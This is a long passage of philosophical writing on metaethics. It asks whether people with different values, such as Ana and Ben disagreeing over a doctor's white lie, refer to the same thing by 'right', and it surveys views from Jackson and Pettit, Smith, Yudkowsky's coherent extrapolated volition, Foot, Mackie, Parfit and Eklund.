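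Expressivists can explain why people see disagreement even when they doubt that anyone is incorrect. But in about three-quarters of the relevant answers in Pölzler and Wright's study, participants classified moral sentences as able to be true or false.

Different speakers may also follow different rules. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which people who were more open to new experiences gave more relativist answers. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports that younger participants treated ethical statements as less objective than older ones did. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo found in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014) that the same person's answers can also depend on the moral issue and on who disagrees. If the way people use "right" determines what it refers to, there may not be a single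 rule for everyone.

The way a community uses the word "right" may not even settle what a single speaker means by it. In everyday conversation, people mostly talk to others with similar values, so whether "right" refers to the speaker's values, the community's or something independent of both usually makes no difference to what they say. Ana and Ben could have used the word for years, agreeing about kind truths and cruel lies, without settling whether one of them has to be wrong about the doctor's lie.

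## Proposals for one referent that everyone shares

Suppose Ana and Ben have heard every argument and now know that V_A and V_B differ. Each has been using "morality" for their own value structure. The reader who introduced S3 and S4, the structures that implement two speakers' terminal values, described two options for the word. Each speaker could keep it for their own structure and call the other person's something else, such as "pseudo-morality" or "Ben's right". Or both could use it for a new structure, S5, which combines S3 and S4 in some way. They would then mean the same thing by "morality", but S5 wouldn't implement the terminal values of either.

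The second option gives them a common referent simply because they decide to have one. But it weakens the connection between calling an act right and wanting to do it. If S5 rules out the white lie, Ana will have to say that the lie isn't right but that she still hopes the doctor tells it. She will then need another word for what she thinks the doctor should do, all things considered, and she and Ben can argue about that word instead.

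### Two syntheses for Ana and Ben

The reader suggested that S5 might be the intersection of the two structures. Under this proposal, an act is right only if it scores above zero by both V_A and V_B. Ana and Ben could also add their scores, which gives (3w + h) + (w + 3h) = 4w + 4h.

| Act | Score by V_A | Score by V_B | Right by the overlap | Sum | Right by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind truth | 4 | 4 | yes | 8 | yes |
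| White lie | 5 | −1 | no | 4 | yes |
| Cruel lie | −4 | −4 | no | −8 | no |
| Painful truth | −2 | 2 | no | 0 | no |

The overlap approves only the kind truth, while the sum also approves the white lie. Suppose the doctor tells the lie if it is right and otherwise says nothing, and saying nothing scores zero by both standards. If Ana and Ben adopt the sum instead of the overlap, the doctor lies instead of saying nothing, which is 5 points better for Ana and 1 point worse for Ben. So Ana has a reason to argue for the sum, and Ben for the overlap.

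Ana and Ben could try to settle this by adding up the gains and losses. The total is 5 − 1 = 4, which favours the sum, but Ben has no reason to accept this method if he rejects the sum. They could instead require both to approve any change. Ben would then veto a change from the overlap to the sum, and Ana would veto the reverse, so they would keep whichever they started with. The choice of synthesis is therefore as open to dispute as the white lie was.

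The sum also depends on who is included. With one Ana and n people who share Ben's values, it is (3 + n)w + (1 + 3n)h. The painful truth then scores 2n − 2, so it becomes right at n = 2, and the white lie scores 5 − n, so it stops being right at n = 5. The overlap doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, but one unusual person can leave it empty. If someone enjoys both suffering and deceit and has the standard −w − h, every act that Ana and Ben both approve of scores below zero for him, so no act is right.

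A compromise may still be the best way for Ana and Ben to run a hospital together. But it determines what they will call right from now on, and before they agreed on anything, they were already arguing about whether the lie was right.

### Doing without the word

People could also stop using moral words and say what they mean in other terms. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* recommends this and illustrates it with imaginary dialogues. In one, the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism is better than a northern European welfare state. By "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the wellbeing of conscious creatures, so evidence about people's lives can settle the question, and it favours the welfare state. In another, the theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities. By "ought" he means "approved of by an essentially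 just and loving God". Muehlhauser, who doesn't believe in God, replies that this definition doesn't connect to reality.

A critic can reply that the translations hide a disagreement about what matters. Once Ana and Ben have translated "right" into scores by V_A and V_B, they can accept each other's statements and still argue about what the doctor should have said.

Muehlhauser partly anticipates this. An austere metaethicist, in his terms, asks someone what she means by "right" and then answers the question she has defined. An empathic metaethicist would help someone who doesn't know what she means, by investigating the mental processes that led her to ask. Muehlhauser suspects that the definitions people give for "ought" never match what they intend by it. If so, Ana's translation may have left out part of her question by replacing the word too early. An empathic investigation might find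 that she and Ben were asking the same thing, but nobody has carried one out.

Some people call a moral code objective if it doesn't depend on human opinion. The same post points out that, by this test, a code defined by the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, is objective. Everyone could agree to use "right" for whatever Washoe prefers, and they would all be referring to the same thing. Finding something that everyone could refer to is therefore easy, but every proposal for a common referent also has the harder task of explaining why "right", as people already use it, refers to that thing and not to another.

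### The pie in the forest

Perhaps people share the aim of reaching agreement, and "right" refers to whatever everyone can be persuaded to call right. Yudkowsky considers a similar definition of "fair", using an example in which five people find a pie in a forest that none of them made. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have the whole pie, and nobody can persuade him otherwise.

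Yudkowsky objects that if "fair" means only "what everyone can be persuaded to call fair", it means nothing. He compares it to a made-up word, "xyblz", defined as whatever everyone can be persuaded to call xyblz. The five people couldn't discuss whether equal shares are xyblz, because each would be waiting to find out what the others thought. "Fair" must already mean something if people can give each other reasons for calling a division fair. Yudkowsky thinks that, given what it does mean, Dennis should get a fifth of the pie whatever he says, even if he claims that it is fair for him to choose the method of division.

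Some readers defended agreement, and one pointed out that defining "red" as "whatever everyone agrees is red" works well for most purposes. It works only because people can see the colour and have learned a word for it. Their agreement is good evidence of what "red" refers to, but when they look at a tomato, they notice its colour rather than the agreement.

Another reader proposed that a division is fair if everyone involved freely agrees to it. This definition isn't empty, because we can find out whether Dennis will accept a fifth of the pie without first deciding whether a fifth is fair. However, it gives him a veto, since no division is fair as long as he holds out. The reader accepted that giving him a fifth would then be unfair, just as giving him nothing would be, but most people would say that a fifth is at least fairer than nothing.

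Rejecting Dennis's claim doesn't show that equal shares are fair. Readers also suggested dividing the pie by body weight, metabolic rate or hunger, or giving something extra to whoever found it. If Dennis weighs 140 kilograms and the other four people weigh 50, 60, 70 and 80, dividing by body weight would give him 35%. None of these rules gives him the pie just because he demands it. So "fair" may have enough content to rule out Dennis's claim but not enough to decide between an equal share of 20% and a share by weight of 35%.

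Anyone who explains "right" in terms of agreement therefore has to say what people agree about without using "right" or an equivalent term. People might agree in what they want, what they do or which theory they accept.

### Mature folk morality

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, choose a theory. They hold that moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the set of beliefs that ordinary people rely on when they use these words. It has three kinds of clauses:

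- Input clauses lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong".
- Internal clauses connect moral words to each other. For example, the best available act is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour. People who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Parents teach all three when they point out examples of kindness, explain what follows from calling something wrong, and show how a person who thinks it is wrong should behave.

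To turn this into a definition of "right", write out folk morality as one long sentence T and replace each moral word in it with a variable. Then

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y has xᵢ],

where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". In words, an act is right if there are properties related to each other as folk morality requires, and the act has the one in the place of "right". The definition contains no moral words, because the variables have replaced them all. Similarly, if a witness says that one stranger stole a key and gave it to another, who opened the safe, we can look for the thief without knowing anyone's name.

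Jackson and Pettit define moral words by mature folk morality, the theory that people would converge on after removing the prejudices and contradictions from their present moral beliefs. They think this explains why philosophers argue as they do. Critics of utilitarianism say that it permits punishing the innocent and demands too much of people, and utilitarians try to explain these objections away. If utilitarians succeeded in every case, Jackson and Pettit say, the argument would be over. On this definition, if mature folk morality approves of the doctor's lie, Ben has been wrong about the lie all along, and he and Ana have been talking about the same thing.

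If people never converge on one theory, Jackson and Pettit say, there may be several mature theories that agree about a great deal. People who hold different theories wouldn't then give moral words exactly the same meanings. They could still really disagree about many issues, but some of their disputes would be merely verbal. Ana and Ben's dispute about the white lie would probably be verbal, since their theories would differ about such cases.

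They deny that this is a special problem for them. On any theory, it is an empirical question whether two people mean the same thing by "morally right", just as it is whether "moralno dobro" in Croatian means "morally good". People can also intend to share a meaning and fail. This seems right, although theories differ in what they require for people to share a meaning. A theory that allows people's moral beliefs to be badly wrong can more easily give them a common referent than one that builds those beliefs into the meaning.

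Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises a different problem. The definition assumes that only one set of properties fits folk morality, but a theory weak enough to guarantee that something fits it may be weak enough for several things to fit. Suppose the theory contains only two clauses that Ana and Ben both accept, that kind truths are right and that cruel lies aren't. "Scores above zero by V_A", "scores above zero by V_B" and "scores above zero by 4w + 4h" each fit in the place of "right". Adding the clause that comforting lies are right would rule out V_B, but then Ben wouldn't accept the theory. Adding everything that either of them believes would make the theory contradictory, so nothing would fit it.

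One could choose whichever property fits best, but it might not fit well. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* quotes Lewis on what to do when nothing perfectly deserves the name "value". We can announce that there are no values, or give the name to something that nearly deserves it. Lewis thought the choice was mainly a matter of temperament and preferred the second, calmer option. On that view, an error theorist and a follower of Jackson and Pettit might agree about everything except how well a property has to fit before we call it rightness.

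### What every rational agent would want

Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* relies on people's desires instead of their beliefs. It requires that everyone, if fully rational, would converge on the same desires about what is worth having for its own sake. These shared desires would determine what is desirable, and the part of it that concerns people's flourishing or equal respect for them would be moral.

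The requirement covers every possible agent, including any possible Pebblesorter. Smith explains why by imagining a world where everyone happens to want only as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only by accident. If they had wanted something else, other things would have been desirable, which he thinks would be a form of relativism.

This condition is much stronger than agreement among human beings. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that it requires unanimity, which leaves Smith open to Gilbert Harman's argument about a successful criminal. If such a man could be fully rational and still not want what everyone else wants, the condition fails. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith hadn't adequately supported either of his main claims: that there are no reasons for action unless fully rational agents converge, and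 that we can have some confidence that they would.

Smith had expected that as people argued about morality and learned to reason better, their beliefs about what is desirable would become more alike, and their desires would follow. He now says this attempt to vindicate morality failed, and he uses two imaginary philosophers to explain why. Shinger is a utilitarian, and Shcanlon thinks morality consists of principles for living together that people could justify to each other. Each studies the other's arguments carefully, finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting their premises, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and matching desires.

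If either of them has made a mistake, Smith has to be able to identify it. He can't say that the better reasoner is the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because the convergence of good reasoners was supposed to show that such knowledge exists. In the book, he blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he didn't show how to recognise either without already knowing which conclusions good reasoners would reach. The difficulty resembles the one with "xyblz". If asking what is desirable is just asking what ideal reasoners would converge on, the reasoners need some other source of premises before they can begin.

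If people don't converge, Jackson and Pettit can fall back on several theories, but Smith has no such option. If even one possible rational agent fails to converge with the rest, nothing is desirable in the required sense and error theory is correct. Smith acknowledges that a reader with only the book's arguments could reasonably draw this conclusion.

Smith now tries to derive the convergence from the nature of agency. What kind of thing something is can give us a standard for judging it. A parasite lives off a host, so we can rank parasites by how well they do that. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so we can rank agents by how well they do both. Smith thinks an ideal agent would also have certain desires, including a desire to help others know the world and get what they want, and a desire not to interfere when they do so. Every reflective agent, human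 or not, would then have the same obligations.

Smith's proposal would give Ana and Ben a common referent without assuming that they already want the same things. But a parasite can be excellent of its kind and do only harm, so Smith has to show that an agent who is excellent of its kind must care about others. Even if he can, the doctor's lie remains a difficult case, though Ana and Ben could at least be arguing about a question that has an answer. The lie interferes with the patient's knowledge of the world, but it may also give her the calm last weeks that she wants most.

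### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is less demanding. It starts from what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it gives weight to those wishes where they agree. He designed it as a goal for a very powerful AI. As a theory of reference, it would make "right" refer to whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes favour. Aliens with different values could then use a similar word for something else, which Smith's theory doesn't allow.

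*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* describes the idea as a function that we could compute by extrapolating the motivations in "my brain". Taken literally, this is speaker-fixed reference again, with one function for Ana and another for Ben. To produce a common referent, the proposal has to combine everyone's extrapolated wishes. That is easy if reflection makes people's wishes more alike, but there is little evidence that it would.

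If people still disagree after reflection, the result depends on how much agreement counts as coherence. Suppose a population of 100 has these standards after all correction is complete:

- 40 people have 3w + h.
- 30 people have 3w + 4h.
- 30 people have w + 3h.

The white lie scores 5, 2 and −1 by these standards, so 70 people approve of it. The painful truth scores −2, 1 and 2, so 60 people approve. If coherence means that more than half agree, both acts are right. If it requires two-thirds, only the lie is right, and if it requires three-quarters, neither is. Someone has to choose the threshold, and people who know the approval numbers in advance have the same reasons to argue about it that Ana and Ben had for arguing about the overlap and the sum.

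A high threshold may be sensible for an AI that could do enormous damage, because it can leave things alone where people disagree. A doctor can't always do that. If a dying patient asks whether she will recover and the doctor says nothing, the patient may take the silence as an answer.

### The wellbeing of creatures that can flourish

Some people on the forum thought that "right" has a fixed subject matter, as "healthy" does. They took it to refer to a large and complicated standard concerning the wellbeing of creatures that can flourish. On their view, the topic that people use the word to discuss determines what it refers to, so even a Pebblesorter could understand the word without caring about that topic.

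The defender of this view used health to explain how people can disagree about morality and still mean the same thing by it. One person may pay more attention to diet and another to exercise, but the ways to be healthy are few compared with the countless ways to be unhealthy. He said that torturing everyone forever would likewise be wrong whichever aspect of wellbeing someone emphasised. He called this pluralism and denied that it was relativism.

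The comparison works well for torture, but less well when one aspect of health conflicts with another. If a drug strengthens a patient's heart and damages her joints, the meaning of "healthy" may not determine whether the drug makes her healthier. The defender accepted that some people may weigh aspects of wellbeing differently even after correcting every bias, and that arguments can't resolve such a disagreement.

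In Ana and Ben's case, the common referent depends on whether honesty is part of wellbeing. If it isn't, "right" refers to w alone, and the four acts score 1, 2, −1 and −1. Ana is then correct about all four, and Ben is wrong about the white lie and the painful truth. He could fairly object that the definition simply favors her view. If honesty is part of wellbeing, the standard is some combination pw + qh, and the subject matter doesn't determine p and q. Ana and Ben would then share a topic, but their words might still refer to different standards.

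A harder test is whether someone who cares nothing for other people's wellbeing can make moral judgements. The defender answered that a sociopath makes one only when he is thinking about people's wellbeing. If he just calls killing good, he isn't thinking about anyone's wellbeing, so he makes no moral judgement. If he says that killing his neighbour would be good because everyone else would be better off, he makes a moral judgement, even if it is false.

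That seems right, but the same test gives an odd result for people who aren't sociopaths. A man may believe that he must avenge his brother even though it will make everyone's life worse, including his own. He isn't thinking about wellbeing or enjoyment, so if moral judgements have to be about wellbeing, he isn't making one, although he may feel that he is obeying the most serious moral demand he has ever faced. The defender could say that the man is making a false claim about wellbeing, but the man would agree that revenge does nobody any good.

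The defender and his opponent gave different answers about sociopaths, but they agreed about what sociopaths value and what would help others flourish. They ended up considering whether to avoid the phrase "moral judgement", but the defender was reluctant to give up such a powerful word.

### The requirements of cooperation

One reader thought that the subject matter of "morality" included cooperation as well as wellbeing. In his view, a creature that cares most about prime-numbered heaps isn't doing morality, just as someone who watches sheep enter a fold and says "one, two, seventeen, six, one, two" isn't counting. He thought that human morality approximates mathematical truths about how agents can do well together, much as human counting approximates truths about numbers. He first offered this view as an interpretation of Yudkowsky, but later withdrew the claim that it was Yudkowsky's.

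The proposal has an advantage over many others because it explains why people have moral words. Jackson and Pettit note that a hermit can do as he likes, while people who live together have to deal with conflicting interests. They think moral language developed because it helped people settle such conflicts and cooperate. If so, the word "right" would be connected to cooperation even for speakers who have never thought about its origin.

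Cooperation can also bring people with different values closer together. If every patient knew that doctors lie to the dying, reassurance would no longer calm anyone. The lie's effect on welfare would fall from 2 to 0, so the lie would score −1 by V_A and −3 by V_B. Ana would then have as much reason as Ben to reject a public rule that allowed the lie.

But several rules may support cooperation equally well. Doctors could tell every patient the truth, or ask patients on admission how much they want to know. Patients could trust doctors under either rule, and Ana and Ben might still disagree about which to adopt. A group can also cooperate successfully to rob its neighbours. Another reader pointed out that a paperclip maximiser could agree that cooperation is useful, since it might lead to more paperclips. It could understand cooperation fully without valuing it for its own sake.

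If "right" depends on what particular people have agreed to do together, moral words may also apply to too few people. Smith makes this objection to Harman, who thinks that people have obligations only if they share cooperative intentions with others. A selfish man powerful enough to need nobody would then have no obligations. Smith says David Gauthier's theory has a similar consequence, because it limits obligations to people whose intentions others can read fairly well. A theorist could avoid this by taking "right" to refer to the rules that everyone would need to cooperate, whether or not they want to. But then she has to explain which rules those are, since people could cooperate in many ways.

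### Special properties and the role of "ought"

All of these proposals are attempts to find the referent in what people want, believe or talk about. On another view, the referent also depends partly on what the world is like. Suppose "grue" applies to things that are green until the year 3000 and blue afterwards. Everything people have ever called green has also been grue, but "green" doesn't mean grue. Lewis explained this by saying that some properties mark more natural divisions in the world than others, and that when several properties fit the way people use a word, the word tends to refer to the most natural one. Philosophers call these more natural properties reference magnets.

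Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson have used this idea to answer the Moral Twin Earth objection. If one moral property is special enough, "right" could refer to it on both planets, even though people on each planet use the word differently. Ana and Ben could also both be referring to it. Smith is tempted by the idea that basic features of the world attract the reference of our words in this way, but he doesn't commit to it.

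A whole community could then be wrong about morality and still be talking about it. But we need a reason to think that a moral property has this special status, and simplicity alone won't provide one. "Improves welfare" is the simplest standard that Ana and Ben have considered, but if simplicity determined what "morality" refers to, honesty would count for nothing, although both of them care about it. If no moral property is special, nothing makes their words refer to the same thing, and if several are, the word may not have a definite referent.

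Ralph Wedgwood's conceptual role semantics instead explains the meaning of "ought" by its role in reasoning about what to do. Roughly, someone who accepts "I ought to do this" is committed to planning to do it, and "ought" refers to whatever would make plans formed in this way correct. Ana and Ben both use "ought" in this way, so they refer to the same thing even though they reach opposite decisions. This explains why they seem to disagree even after they have agreed about all their scores.

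But the explanation works only if a plan can be correct independently of the planner's values. Otherwise Ana's and Ben's words have the same role but no common referent. If one standard of correctness applies to every plan, it applies to the Pebblesorters' plans too. They use "p-right" to decide what to do, so the word would mean what our last "ought" means. When they split a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19, they might then be making a mistake in their own terms.

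## Whether "morality" is more than an ordinary word

If Pebblesorters can be wrong about what they ought to do, moral words have a hold over them that "prime" doesn't have over people who don't care about numbers. Someone who thinks that "morality" is more than an ordinary word may have this hold in mind, or may mean something weaker. There are at least four different claims:

- "Right" has an unusual kind of meaning. It doesn't describe acts in the way that "quick" or "expensive" does.
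- "Right" refers to whatever its speakers happen to care about most.
- Using the word has a distinctive social effect. A nurse who hears "I'd rather you didn't lie to him" learns what a colleague prefers, but if she hears "it's wrong to lie to him", she can expect blame for going ahead.
- What "right" refers to has normative authority over every agent, including those who don't care about it.

A word can be special in one of these ways but not the others. Swear words have a strong social effect, but nobody thinks they name an authority. If people cared about nothing except breathing, "oxygen" would refer to what they cared about most, but its meaning would still be ordinary.

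### A name for what people care about

The defender of the fixed-concept account thought "right" was special only because it names something human beings value for its own sake. His opponent replied that if speakers' value structures turn out to differ, the word names no common human value and is just another word.

The reply leaves out a difference between "right" and "home". "Home" refers to a different place for each speaker, and most people care a great deal about the place it refers to. Likewise, if Ana's "right" refers to V_A and Ben's to V_B, each still uses the word for what matters most to them. But they can no longer assume that an argument about what is right is about something they both care about. Losing that assumption matters more for "right" than for "home", because people try to persuade each other about what is right, but not about where home is.

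Another reader had thought Yudkowsky was making a bolder claim, that calling human values "right" tells us something about them that calling human languages "easily speakable" doesn't tell us about those languages. The defender asked in reply whether English is the easiest language if "easiest" means "easiest for an English speaker". On that definition, "English is the easiest language" is true even when someone in Osaka says it. But accepting the sentence won't make English any easier for a child in Osaka, and a Pebblesorter may likewise accept that saving lives is right without being moved to save any.

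### Replacing "right" with "p-right"

Yudkowsky gives reasons for preferring human values, such as that a galaxy full of sorted pebbles would be boring, but he doesn't think the Pebblesorters have to find them persuasive. He chooses the human standard because it is right, while they choose theirs because it is p-right. They find music p-pointless because it doesn't help anyone sort pebbles, and they would gladly die to fill the galaxy with prime-numbered heaps.

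He also denies that human morality is arbitrary. He calls an act arbitrary if we would expect a justification for it and there isn't one. Saving a child has a justification, since the child lives. Splitting a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 has only a p-justification, because 19 is prime and 38 isn't.

Several readers objected that a Pebblesorter could make the same speech with the words exchanged:

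| Said by a human being | Said by a Pebblesorter |
|---|---|
| We choose our standard because it is right, not because it is ours. | We choose our standard because it is p-right, not because it is ours. |
| Your standard is arbitrary. | Your standard is p-arbitrary. |
| We are better than you. | We are p-better than you. |
| We should do what we should do. | We p-should do what we p-should do. |

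On Yudkowsky's account, every sentence in the table is true. One reader said this symmetry was enough for him to call the view moral relativism, though he saw no point in arguing about the label.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't single out the human standard from a neutral position, because each reason he gives has a counterpart that a Pebblesorter would find equally convincing. The same is true one level up, as the last row of the table illustrates.

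But the symmetry doesn't show that "right" and "p-right" refer to the same thing, or that "saving lives is right" is false or doubtful. Similarly, in mathematics, i and −i are both square roots of −1. If we replace i with −i throughout a true equation of ordinary complex arithmetic, the result is always true. For example, (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5 becomes (2 − i)(2 + i) = 5. Nobody concludes from this that i and −i are the same number, or that i² = −1 is doubtful. But a mathematician would have no grounds for calling i the superior root.

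One reader tried to break the symmetry by looking for values that any agent must pursue to achieve anything else. Knowledge and resources are plausible examples, since they help with both saving children and sorting pebbles. Another reader replied that even these can be useless or harmful for some goals, depending on what other powerful agents are around. Even if every agent needed them, we would learn only which means to acquire, since a human and a Pebblesorter could collect the same resources and use them for different ends.

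Another objection was that morality is supposed to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and if each group uses the word for its own interests, the group with more guns will win. Someone replied that humans probably wouldn't think it right to destroy or reprogram the Pebblesorters, whereas it might be p-right for the Pebblesorters to reprogram us. If so, the two standards differ in more than their labels, because only the human one would let the other species stay as it is. We can count this in favour of our standard, but a Pebblesorter would care only about how it affected the heaps.

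### Etiquette and the smoking room

Kant held that moral requirements differ in kind from advice about getting what one wants. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because of his desires or interests, while a categorical imperative applies regardless of them. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical than the rules of etiquette.

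She begins with a real difference in how people use "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train and then learn that he isn't going home after all, we withdraw the advice. But if we tell him that he shouldn't cheat someone, we don't withdraw that when we learn that he wants to.

But etiquette works in the same way. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't say he was mistaken on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him.

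A person can reasonably ask why he should bother with etiquette, so nobody concludes that it has authority over everyone. If morality is different, moral considerations must automatically give every agent a reason to act. Foot thinks that all attempts to prove this have relied on an illegitimate assumption. A man who says "Immoral, so what?" may be guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency", since he isn't breaking a rule he has accepted. Nor is he necessarily irrational, because for Foot irrational actions are those that in some way defeat the agent's own purposes.

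She also asks what people mean when they say that we *have to* do what morality requires. A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him. Someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer later, and a nurse has to make her rounds at a certain time because she has accepted the job. Morality is supposed to bind people even without compulsion, penalties or an accepted role. Foot suspects that there is no further sense of "have to", only a feeling left by strict moral teaching. She compares this to feeling as if one is falling without believing that one is moving downwards, which we can describe without a special sense of "falling".

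Foot doesn't think her conclusion would destroy morality. Someone may help others because he wants them to do well, with no ulterior motive and no thought of duty. If he stopped caring, it would still be correct to say that he ought to care, but that fact alone wouldn't give him a reason to. She thinks philosophers who believe it would are trying to give "ought" a "magic force". During the German siege of Leningrad, only the citizens' loyalty to the city stood between them and the enemy. That loyalty could in principle have failed, but they held out without worrying about this. Foot thinks moral people could similarly see themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice.

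This account explains how a man can truly say "I know it's wrong and I don't care", as he could about a breach of etiquette. Shared teaching supports the use of the word whether or not he cares. Speaker-fixed reference has more trouble explaining his statement. But Foot's comparison with etiquette may fit a society's customs better than what philosophers mean by "morality". *Doing Moral Philosophy Without Normativity* quotes Stephen Darwall's remark that philosophers use the word for something different from the morality of ancient Athens or of any individual. If Athenian teaching had supported slavery, Foot's comparison would imply that Athenians who condemned it were like guests who disagreed with the accepted rules for invitations.

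Volunteers also need a common cause. In *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives*, a response to an earlier version of Foot's argument, Beck (1971) describes a system of hypothetical imperatives as workable if people share the relevant desires. Ana and Ben could volunteer together against cruel lies but not against white lies, because they don't both want to prevent those.

Foot later abandoned a central premise, that reasons must depend on an agent's desires. She says in *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?* that she had taken this for granted, in a passage reproduced in a forum post called *Furthering Philippa Foot*. If reasons needn't depend on desires, the amoral man may have a reason to be honest that he fails to recognise. Her comparison with etiquette would still show that the way people use "should" doesn't prove that he has one.

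### An authority that nothing has

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie agreed that nothing in the world has authority over agents regardless of what they want. But in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that ordinary moral judgements include a claim to such authority. The resulting argument for error theory is short:

1. To call an act wrong is partly to say that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want.
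2. Nothing gives everyone a reason to act whatever they want.
3. So no act is wrong.

Mackie supported the second premise by arguing that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of. Recognising one would by itself have to show a person what to do and motivate her to do it, and we would need a special faculty to detect it.

Foot can accept the second premise and reject the first. For her, the sense of authority is a feeling that accompanies the word, so "murder is wrong" can be true without it. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), defends the first premise with a comparison to the Polynesian word "tapu". People who called something tapu believed it carried a kind of contamination. Outsiders who don't believe in the contamination conclude that nothing is tapu, rather than that "tapu" refers to whatever the islanders avoid. Joyce thinks inescapable authority is as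 essential to "wrong" as contamination is to "tapu".

However, some words survive the loss of a belief that once seemed essential to them. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut. When physicists split atoms, they kept the word for the things they had been studying instead of concluding that there were no atoms. Whether "wrong" is more like "tapu" or "atom" depends partly on what speakers would do if they became convinced that nothing had the authority. Many participants in Pölzler and Wright's study denied that moral truths were independent of what people think, and they presumably went on calling things wrong. That counts against the first premise, although people who say that morality depends on their culture may still feel that a murderer has a reason to stop, regardless of what he wants.

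### A shared concept of a reason

Realists such as Derek Parfit reject the second premise. Parfit thought that everyone always has a reason to want to avoid agony, regardless of anyone's desires. He also thought that the concept of a reason can't be defined in other words, and can only be explained by getting people to think thoughts that involve it. A Pebblesorter deciding whether to split a heap also seems to be asking what counts in favour of doing it. If it is using the same concept as we do, both Pebblesorters and humans could be wrong about their reasons. This view fits well with Chappell's complaint that people who ask what is right are trying to conform to a standard outside themselves.

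It is hard to explain how such a concept gets its referent. One critic invented "super-reasons", about which we know only that they make some actions things we ought to do. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. A concept with authority but no content can't help someone decide what to do. But if we use what people care about on reflection to explain which acts have super-reasons behind them, the view becomes hard to distinguish from those it was supposed to replace.

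Parfit could reply that we do know something about reasons, because it is obvious that agony counts against an act. Sharon Street's 2006 argument challenges this reply. Natural selection shaped what seems obvious to us, favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If those attitudes had no connection with independent facts about reasons, they would be accurate only by coincidence. If there was a connection, a realist has to explain why evolution would have favoured attitudes that match such facts, when the attitudes' effects on survival already seem to explain why we have them. The argument makes our confidence about these facts harder to justify, though it doesn't show that they don't exist.

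Authority itself is also hard to define. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) object to defining authoritative standards as those that determine what agents ought to do. They argue that the meaning of "ought" changes with context, since people also use it for etiquette and for the rules of a child's treehouse. Nathan Howard and N. G. Laskowski go further and argue that "authoritative normativity", the term philosophers coined for what sets moral obligations apart from those of etiquette, isn't useful enough to keep. If they are right, Mackie and Parfit may have been arguing over something that neither could clearly describe.

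### A rival "ought"

Suppose, despite these doubts, that there are objective facts about what people ought to do. Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) asks what would follow if another community had a rival concept. Eklund (2026) explains in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* that two concepts are conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role (roughly, the same job in guiding and motivating action) but refer to different properties.

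For example, suppose our "ought" refers to what V_A favours, and another community's word, "ought*", to what V_B favours. Each community makes its final decisions with its own word. The doctor then ought to tell the white lie, and she ought* to tell the painful truth. Neither community has a false belief about its own word, and each can know what the other's word refers to.

We would like to know which community is mistaken, but asking which concept the doctor ought to follow doesn't tell us. She ought to do what she ought to do, and she also ought* to do what she ought* to do. If we look for reasons to prefer our concept, the other community can point to reasons* to prefer theirs. "Better", "correct" and "justified" have counterparts too.

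We could try to avoid these words by asking which concept is privileged. Eklund replies with a dilemma. If "privileged" is itself a normative word, it has a counterpart, and the other community's concepts may be privileged*. If it is purely descriptive, it doesn't seem to answer the question of which concept to act on. Even if "ought" refers to a more fundamental feature of the universe than "ought*" does, the doctor can know this and still wonder which of the two to follow. The other community could also propose a different descriptive property, by which its own concept would be the privileged one.

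The problem resembles the symmetry between "right" and "p-right". Eklund considers it a problem for what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting. He thinks it doesn't threaten a realist who holds only that some things objectively ought to happen, because this is still true if other things ought* to happen. Eklund suspects that there may be no further question about which community is right. Yudkowsky similarly accepts the facts about both "right" and "p-right" and doesn't look for a third standard to judge between them.

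Tristram McPherson, in his review of Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts*, praises the book for uncovering the problem but finds ardent realism obscure. He thinks that people who aren't ardent realists may also find the symmetry alarming. He also points out that Eklund uses a single paragraph to reject one of the most natural solutions, which is that only our words refer to genuinely normative properties.

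### Replies to Eklund

The most direct reply is that a rival "ought" is impossible. On Wedgwood's theory, a concept's role in deciding what to do determines what it refers to, so "ought" and "ought*" must refer to the same thing. Eklund considers this the ardent realist's best hope but doubts that it is enough. A community less like ours might have concepts that don't correspond one to one with ours. It might have no word with quite the role of "ought" and still have a complete way of deciding how to live. If we then asked which system to use, we would face the same difficulty.

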